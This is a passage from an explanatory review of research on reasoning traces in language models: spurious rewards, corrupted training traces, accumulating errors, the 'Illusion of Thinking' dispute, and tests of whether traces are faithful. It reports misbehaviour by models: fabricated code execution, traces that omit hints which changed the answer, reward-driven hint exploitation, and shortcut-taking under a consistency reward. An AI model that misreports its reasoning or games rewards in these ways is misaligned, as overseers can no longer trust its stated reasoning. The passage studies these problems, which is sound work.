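Contamination also affects experiments on rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that carried little or no information about the correct answer. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding right answers. The model could therefore achieve most of the gain without being told which answers were right.

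This is surprising because a random reward gives every kind of trace an average advantage of zero. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping rule. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the rule limits changes in a token's probability to 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.85 then has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. If random updates push it below 0.68, the rule blocks further decreases but still allows increases. The upper limit has no effect, since a probability can't exceed 1. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become likelier. A token with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, both of which it can reach, so it gets no one-sided push.

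The dispute is over which existing habits this amplifies. Shao, Li and colleagues point to one they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a program in its trace but doesn't run it. Under spurious rewards, the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. If such a trace also reports the program's output as if the code had run, the model has made up an action, much as o3 did. Training could then make such fabrications more common even though nobody rewarded them.

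Wu and colleagues think that random rewards mainly prompt the model to recall memorised solutions. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step ones. When they rewarded correct answers, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and improved performance little or not at all, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

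They conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. That goes too far, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways. The answers are long decimals, which a model almost never gets exactly right, so the correct reward had to give partial credit for close answers. A random reward might also fail on these problems because the model has no useful behaviour, memorised or not, for it to amplify.

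Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 when its prompt used the standard chat format than when it received the question alone. Much of its improvement during training only brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format, so that part of the apparent gain involved neither memory nor reasoning.

Random rewards produce large gains mostly in the Qwen2.5 family, especially its mathematics models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Both findings are consistent with contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this kind of training activates memorisation shortcuts.

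But *Checking the Checkers* also cites gains in models outside the Qwen family. Some researchers attribute these gains to the strength of the starting model, and the paper treats the question as open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo 2 checkpoints changed by different amounts when trained on the same rollouts with random rewards, so the starting model matters even within one family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination because its training datasets aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But such a list may not reveal every copy of a problem on the web, and the evidence from truncated questions concerns the test problems rather than the training data.

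This matters for the earlier reward experiments because most of them used Qwen models. A rise in accuracy on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 may only mean that the reward made existing knowledge easier to use. The advantage that Wen and colleagues found on AIME 2025 is less open to this objection. The random-reward experiments measure answers, not the validity of the steps, so none of their results show whether the flawed share changed.

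### Learning from irrelevant traces

Memorised answers can explain why a model jumps to the right result, but a model might also write invalid steps because it learned to imitate them. Imitation is easier to test, since researchers can choose the reasoning traces used for training.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Each line of a trace either adds a cell to the list of cells to explore or marks one as explored. A program can check every line, so the measurements don't depend on a judge model.

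Some networks learned from correct traces. Others learned from swapped traces, each taken from an unrelated maze but followed by the right path for the maze in question. Each network trained on 500,000 examples:

| Type of maze | Traces in training | Right answers | Valid traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
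| Cave-like, with loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like, with loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The networks trained on correct traces saw no invalid steps in training and never received a reward. On the cave-like mazes, 19% of their right answers still came with an invalid trace. Since the networks started from random parameters, imitation alone produced these invalid traces.

The networks trained on swapped traces learned to write traces that were always invalid, but they still found the right path at least as often as those trained on correct traces. *Position* (2025), from the same research group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more for accuracy than what the traces mean.

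That conclusion may not apply to large pretrained models. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on descriptions of A* in ordinary language. With swapped traces, it solved 98.0% of the mazes without loops, but it solved 99.7% after fine-tuning with no traces. The model scored higher with correct traces than with swapped ones on all five types of maze tested, with scores of 99.3% and 76.6% on one type. So this model could still learn the task from data with swapped traces, but the traces gave it little or no help.

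### Corrupted steps in ordinary reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, corrupted traces of a more familiar kind. They took 4,618 solutions with right answers by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then repeated the training with altered versions:

| Training traces | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
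|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers instead | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in shuffled order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

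Wrong answers and many false calculations in the examples did little harm. Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. Disrupting the order or relevance of the steps did much more harm. Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns the structure of a long trace from the examples, including when to check a result or try another approach, and depends less on the content of each step.

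Replacing the steps with irrelevant ones hurt this model, whereas swapping whole traces didn't hurt the small maze networks. One likely reason is that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve more than half of the problems with its own reasoning, so bad examples could lower its accuracy. A small network that solves 10% of mazes without a trace has much less accuracy to lose. The swapped maze traces were also internally coherent, while the replacement steps came from a mix of different problems.

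Li and colleagues report that after fine-tuning on the shuffled traces, over 92% of the model's responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Before fine-tuning, the model almost never used such words. The fine-tuned model also referred to calculations it had never made. They didn't measure how many steps were valid, but the data had created a new kind of false reasoning without any reinforcement learning.

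Li and colleagues show that training on traces with wrong answers lowers accuracy only slightly. They do not show whether it also increases the share of right answers that are flawed positives, meaning that their reasoning contains invalid steps.

### The same reward after different training data

Valmeekam and colleagues did make that measurement after adding reinforcement learning. They trained several of the maze networks further with GRPO, including some that had learned from a mixture of correct and swapped traces. The mixed-data networks had seen only 50,000 examples, one-tenth as many as the others. In the table, each cell gives the figure before GRPO first and the figure after it second:

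| Type of maze | Traces in the original training | Right answers | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | All correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 2.9% → 1.8% |
| Without loops | A quarter swapped | 64.7% → 82.5% | 15.1% → 8.1% |
| Without loops | Half swapped | 61.8% → 87.9% | 18.8% → 26.4% |
| Without loops | Three-quarters swapped | 60.0% → 91.2% | 69.7% → 86.8% |
| Cave-like, with loops | All correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 18.9% → 56.6% |

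Accuracy rose in every case, but the flawed share rose in some cases and fell in others. On the mazes without loops, it fell when most of the original traces were correct and rose when at least half were swapped. An outcome reward can reduce or amplify invalid reasoning, depending on what the model learned earlier. A possible explanation is that GRPO reinforces whichever way of writing a trace leads to the right path more reliably. The swapped traces in these networks often worked very well.

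The cave-like mazes are more worrying, because the flawed share tripled even though all the original traces were correct. Sound solutions also fell from about 46% to 39% of all responses, so training did more than add new flawed positives. Formatting errors don't explain the increase. The program rejects a whole trace for one badly formed line, but these errors became less common during GRPO. Across all five types of test maze, traces that went wrong by exploring a cell not on the list rose from 18% to 40% of responses.

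This is the clearest case so far of an outcome reward amplifying invalid steps, but it comes from a small network on an artificial task, and Valmeekam and colleagues report only one GRPO run for each network. The task may also be unusually favourable to invalid traces, since networks trained on swapped traces could find the right path without a single valid trace. In school or competition mathematics, a right answer depends much more on valid steps.

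## Limits of the network and of long step-by-step generation

A model trained on good data with a well-chosen reward could still write false steps, because its network does a limited amount of computation for each token and a long trace gives it many chances to make a mistake. Neither cause depends on what training rewards, although training affects how much harm each one does.

### What one pass can compute

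A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token. Each layer can use all the earlier tokens at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. A long enough calculation in which each step depends on the previous result may therefore not fit into one pass through the layers.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. If the number of layers and the number of bits in each internal number stay fixed as inputs get longer, the network can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is outside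 AC⁰.

With a trace of T intermediate tokens, the same kind of network can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided that the vectors representing its tokens grow slowly with the length of the input. For parity, the trace can state the running result after each bit. For the string 1, 0, 1, the trace would be "odd, odd, even", and each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes a similar construction in which the tokens record the memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With no limit on the length of the trace, a transformer can simulate any such machine.

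The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a particular model finding the parity of 20 bits in one pass. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. Under looser assumptions about precision, a transformer that generates no trace is limited to a larger class, TC⁰, which also allows gates that count. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so in principle a transformer could do it without generating intermediate steps.

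Real models fall far short of that. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns each word a number between −99 and 99, then asked for the sum of several words' numbers. Without a reasoning trace, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. Some Qwen3 models wrote their working inside the answer, although the instructions forbade it. Since the architecture should allow much longer sums, these failures depend at least partly on what the models had learned.

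Training a model to reason doesn't seem to make a single forward pass more powerful. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models use about the same effective depth as their base models, and that the improvement comes from generating longer text. A trace therefore helps only if it writes out enough of the intermediate steps. If one line covers twenty operations that depend on each other, the model may have to guess the result.

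### "Faith and Fate"

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in an influential earlier paper, *Faith and Fate*, that writing out the steps would not be enough. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that could be made gradually harder: multiplication, logic puzzles about houses and their owners, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing any two neighbours. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 was right 59% of the time. On larger problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero in all three tasks.

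Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on each task, using about 1.8 million examples for multiplication. It became nearly perfect on problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Much longer training on multiplication, which cost $50,000 for one run, didn't help. The models often got the first and last digits of a product right, and these can be guessed from a few digits of the two factors. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, and that generating text one token at a time is a fundamental obstacle.

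This conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which tested imitation in models not trained as reasoning models. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a model with an outcome reward on a different task, and it later solved most problems harder than any in its training.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested later models on the list problem. These models could easily state the algorithm, and the prompt gave it in detailed pseudocode. Accuracy still fell as the list grew, following the curve that the paper's model of accumulating errors predicts. This suggests that the later models had the right procedure but sometimes made errors in carrying it out.

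### How small errors accumulate

Suppose that each step is right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the result. A task of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t. With 100 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives a 37% chance of success, and 99.9% gives 90%. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and raising the accuracy to 99.9% extends this to about 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

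They also measured how many dictionary values reasoning models could add in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these figures correspond to accuracies per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. GPT-5 could therefore add 18 times as many values as Gemini 2.5 Pro with an accuracy per step less than 0.2 percentage points higher.

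DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it did not write a reasoning trace. Most of that gap may come simply from writing a trace, because prompting ordinary models to reason step by step also helped them considerably.

### Errors that follow errors

The formula's assumptions don't hold for real models. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for the running total without writing a reasoning trace. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

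The decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. If every earlier answer is correct, any remaining decline must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls as the share of errors rises, the errors are causing that drop, because the length is the same.

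Both effects appeared. The largest models (more than 200 billion parameters) were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the same pattern, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

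Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. But the test setup also removed the traces from earlier turns, and the new traces didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the history reduced the effect in a model without reasoning training, so the improvement may come as much from what was in the context as from the reward.

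The experiment also varied errors in earlier answers rather than in the current trace. A reasoning model can't avoid its own earlier steps in the same way, because they stay in the context until it answers. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of what can happen without recovery. Qwen3-4B, with no reasoning mode, was solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It broke that rule at move 23 and continued with invalid moves for 40 more steps. After these 63 moves, it wrote that all seven disks had reached the right peg, although the shortest solution takes 127.

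Earlier text can also help a model get a later step right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. They gave models the solution strategy and tested each step separately. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when it started there. It got that step right 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two or three steps earlier.

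Pushkin and Abbé also found that the errors were concentrated in a few steps, which differed from model to model. o4-mini often lost a checker when it copied out a long row of identical ones. On some steps it was wrong more than half the time, so taking the majority of repeated answers couldn't fix the problem. With voting, it solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour but only 16% of those with 12. Having it predict several steps ahead and combining the overlapping predictions raised the success rate with 12 checkers to 56%.

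In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were more evenly spread and each step was wrong at most 8% of the time, so voting works well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting on each step separately to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The difficulty was making that many moves without an uncorrected error. Each move was easy enough for the model that the network's computation per token was not the obstacle.

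### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Both puzzles also appear in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that set off a public argument in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples at each level of difficulty.

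On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond some level both scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As difficulty approached the point where they failed, they also wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made almost no difference.

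Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that reasoning models lack general problem-solving ability. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented their paper as support for older criticisms of language models. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argued that the paper had overlooked mundane explanations.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, was the most widely discussed reply. Lawsen's strongest point was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the original paper had marked models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi might not fit into the output. One model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

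The argument that token limits caused the failures is weaker. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, but most models failed with fewer than nine. Lawsen therefore suggested that the models stopped early rather than running out of tokens. In a small number of trials that asked for a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. This shows that they could produce the algorithm, a textbook example, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves one by one.

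In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and those with more than 12 disks. They replied that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 of about 1,000 with ten. A limit on output can't directly cause a wrong move that early. They also noted that models failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

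But early errors are what the accumulation formula predicts. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

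At 99% accuracy per move, the first error is as likely to come before move 69 as after it, however many disks there are. *A model of errors in transformers* supports this account. It tested the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as in the Apple paper, and the decline again fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

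Accumulated errors don't explain the failures on River Crossing, where models went wrong after about four moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran that puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. With a boat that holds four, the model reliably handled 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. Since the model could carry out much longer solutions, the difficulty there seems to be finding one.

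Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had Gemini solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which made output length much less of a constraint. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit of seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, and none of the outputs were cut off.

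Newer models can handle harder problems, but they still fail when the problems get complex enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided a complete collapse at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and every model failed at the fifth level of a water-jug measuring puzzle. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could give the next step of a problem at increasing depths. At a depth of 127, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus each got 3 out of 100 answers right without tools. At 255, Sol got 1 out of 100 right without tools, compared with 88% with them. Having a program do the calculation avoids many of the errors, but it doesn't show that the model's own steps have improved.

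### Temperature and length limits

Some errors depend on the sampling temperature a developer chooses. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the right digit has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has 1%. At T = 1, the model writes the wrong digit once in 100 times, and at T = 0.6 about once in 2,100. Over 100 such choices, lowering T from 1 to 0.6 raises the chance of making no mistake from 37% to 95%.

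Lowering the temperature makes an error more likely when the wrong digit is more probable than the right one. If the right digit has a 40% chance at T = 1, it has a 34% chance at T = 0.6 and no chance at T = 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Lowering the temperature would also make errors more likely at the few hard steps that Pushkin and Abbé found, if the most probable token at those steps is wrong.

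This may explain a result from Shojaee and colleagues. With eight disks, DeepSeek-R1's success rate was 18.2% under ordinary sampling and zero at temperature zero. They conclude that random sampling isn't the main cause of the collapse, which seems right. But the test doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because a model can also make mistakes at temperature zero. Sinha and colleagues saw the same decline over many turns at that setting.

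A limit on length can cut a trace short or leave too little room for a later step. Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their previous total before each new addition. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Rerunning the same model with only the limit raised would show which of these errors the limit caused.

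### Same architecture, different errors

Two checkpoints from one training run have the same architecture and do the same amount of computation per token. If one makes more errors under the same conditions, and the difference is too large to be chance, training must have caused it. The architecture alone therefore can't explain why the share of flawed reasoning tripled during reinforcement learning in Valmeekam and colleagues' cave-like mazes.

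Even when an error comes from a limit of the architecture, training may have contributed to it by making the model's traces longer. If reinforcement learning lengthens traces from 100 steps to 1,000 while accuracy stays at 99.9% per step, the share of traces with at least one wrong step rises from about 10% to 63%. Accuracy on the final answers could rise too, if the extra steps include checks that catch the mistakes. Comparing errors per trace would suggest that training had made the reasoning worse, even though the error rate per step had not changed.

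Shorter traces can expose the other limit, on computation per token, because each step then requires more computation. Hu and colleagues describe research in which responses became shorter and then longer during reinforcement learning. The same run could therefore come closer to the per-token limit at one checkpoint and to the limit on trace length at another.

Accumulated slips explain wrong answers better than they explain flawed positives (right answers with faulty reasoning). In a running sum, one wrong addition makes the total wrong unless another error cancels it or the model corrects it. A right answer after an uncorrected false step needs another explanation, such as a recalled answer, a lucky guess or a problem in which the false step doesn't affect the result.

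## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model can write a false step and still reach the right answer because it never used that step. It may have recalled the answer or computed it inside the network, in which case the written step is a false account of how it got the answer. If the model did rely on the step, the step is a real error in the working, and the answer is right by luck. An outcome reward tends to correct a false step only if the model relies on it.

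### Cutting and editing the trace

The basic test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. In a truncation test, researchers cut the trace off partway and make the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same with most of the trace removed, the removed part probably contributed little. In an editing test, they put a mistake into the trace and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on Claude models in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the trace's influence varied greatly from task to task.

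Editing tests are harder to interpret than they look. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) had nine open-weight reasoning models continue from altered versions of their own traces. One mathematics problem asked for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original (the answer is 64). One edit inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. For nearly every problem in most settings, most of the eight continuations sampled after each edit still reached the right answer. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and larger models were more robust.

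The models could have recovered without ignoring their traces. They could keep writing after the edit, and they often wrote something like "wait" and corrected the mistake. The false fact about 64 also contradicts the question, which makes it fairly easy to catch. Paraphrasing a trace kept its meaning but removed many of these expressions of doubt, and it lowered accuracy, so the text clearly had some effect. The test also used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and models can recover more easily on such problems.

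*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two variants that help separate these explanations. One ends the trace immediately after the inserted error, so a model that still answers correctly must have ignored the error or corrected it without writing anything. The other hides the question, so the corrupted trace is the only source for the answer.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons of models before and after training. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites research in which answers followed a corrupted step less often after training for reasoning. The training may have weakened the link between trace and answer, or it may have made the models better at catching errors. Models that read a trace also tend to follow the final answer it states, especially if they are small, according to *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026). An edit that changes the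 stated answer may therefore test copying more than reasoning.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the truncation test into a number that they can follow through training. They cut the trace after each token, force an answer and record the probability of the answer that the model gave originally. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

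CIR = (1/T) · [JS(p₁, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

where T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of that answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no event such as "the model gives this answer", it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

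where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 however much of the trace the model is given. Then every term is zero, and so is the CIR. If the probability is 0.1 during the first half of the trace and 0.9 afterwards, each term in the first half compares 0.1 with 0.9. Their average, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the divergence is about 0.53 bits. The terms in the second half are zero, so the average over the whole trace is about 0.27 bits.

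| Probability of the final answer | CIR, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 0 |
| 0.1 for the first tenth, then 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 for the first half, then 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 until the last token, then 0.9 | about 0.53 |

(The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms. With natural logarithms, the figures would be about 30% smaller.)

In the second row, the answer depends on the trace as much as in the third row, but the CIR is only a fifth as high because the model settles on the answer earlier and spends the rest of the trace on something else, perhaps checking. A CIR near zero can therefore mean either that the model had its answer before it began to write, as Yu and colleagues interpret it, or that it worked out the answer early in the trace and kept writing.

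Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can reach the same answer from the trace without seeing the question. They delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A trace that includes intermediate results should pass, but one that contains only a plan should fail because a reader without the question has nothing to apply the plan to. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can pass with steps missing. A trace can also pass when both answers are wrong, as long as they agree.

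### Outcome training on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. They used GRPO with an outcome reward, 20,000 examples per task and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1.

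After training, causal importance and sufficiency each fell on a little under half of the tasks. This is poor evidence that outcome rewards generally weaken the link between trace and answer, but it does show that they don't reliably strengthen it. Tasks that scored low before training tended to score low afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

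Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. On the hardest MATH problems, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Perhaps the model can't get much better at such problems without writing out its reasoning, but can learn to solve many of the puzzles without doing so.

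A second training run supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues trained the model on the same tasks with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, training with a trace left accuracy about 5 points lower on average than training without one. On the other tasks, it left accuracy 18 points higher. This comparison is better evidence than a low CIR alone because it doesn't depend on where in the trace the model settled on its answer.

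Many of the unused traces omitted the working rather than getting it wrong. When asked to apply a series of operations to a matrix, the trained model listed the operations but never wrote down a resulting matrix. After training on a number puzzle called Futoshiki, Llama 3.2-3B ended up writing "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's format description.

These models are small and write short traces, so the results may not apply to large reasoning models that write thousands of tokens on problems they couldn't solve without written reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B, sufficiency generally rose during training, although causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks.

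### Restoring the link

Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the traces matter more. The first was a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They had o3-mini write example traces for eight of the tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. The model learned to imitate these traces but not the final answers. The outcome reward afterwards was the same as before.

| Example traces | Causal importance after RL | Sufficiency after RL |
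|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Even two examples helped. Two examples can't teach much about a task, so they probably taught the model to write out its intermediate results, and the outcome reward then reinforced a habit that had become useful. As in Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes, the reward's effect depended on what the model had already learned to write.

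The second method added one of the measures to the outcome reward. Training on either measure generally raised the other as well and left accuracy about the same. The rise in the other measure is more convincing, since any model should improve on the score it is trained on. A model could also raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace, but the improvement remained when Yu and colleagues removed such repetition before scoring.

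*Why2Speak* (2026) tested a similar idea by rewarding a model, which could either act or abstain, for depending on its trace. It found no measurable improvement over an accuracy reward, or even over the starting model. The suggested explanation is that disturbing the trace affected the model mostly by changing the format. If so, a model can earn the reward by depending on the presence of text in the reasoning slot, whatever that text contains. Replacing the trace with meaningless filler would help to detect this, because it shows how much of the effect comes from format alone. Results also varied more among three runs with the same accuracy reward than between different rewards, so a single successful run is weak evidence that this kind of repair works.

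A stricter reward can fail too. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that take images and text. A judge model checked whether each trace was correct and consistent with its answer, and by this standard the traces often got worse during training. When the reward gave credit only for right answers with consistent traces, the models settled on shortcuts instead of learning to tell valid traces from invalid ones.

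### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers can also add something to the prompt that may change the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer. If the trace then gives reasons for A without mentioning the professor, researchers usually call it unfaithful.

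Young describes the best-known version, by Chen and colleagues (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised such rates modestly before they levelled off. In another experiment, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Young takes this to mean that outcome training causes behaviour and stated reasoning to diverge. But a low rate at the end of training could also mean that the models never mentioned such hints and training didn't teach them to. The modest rise in the first experiment is evidence that outcome training doesn't generally cause such a divergence.

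Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Some newer models therefore do much better than the two in the earlier study. Models also acknowledged hints that encouraged agreement with the user more often (53.9%) than hints in the "consistency" category (35.5%).

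Young reports that training method and model family predict these rates better than size does. But with only 12 models from nine families, the effect of training method is hard to separate from other differences between developers. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

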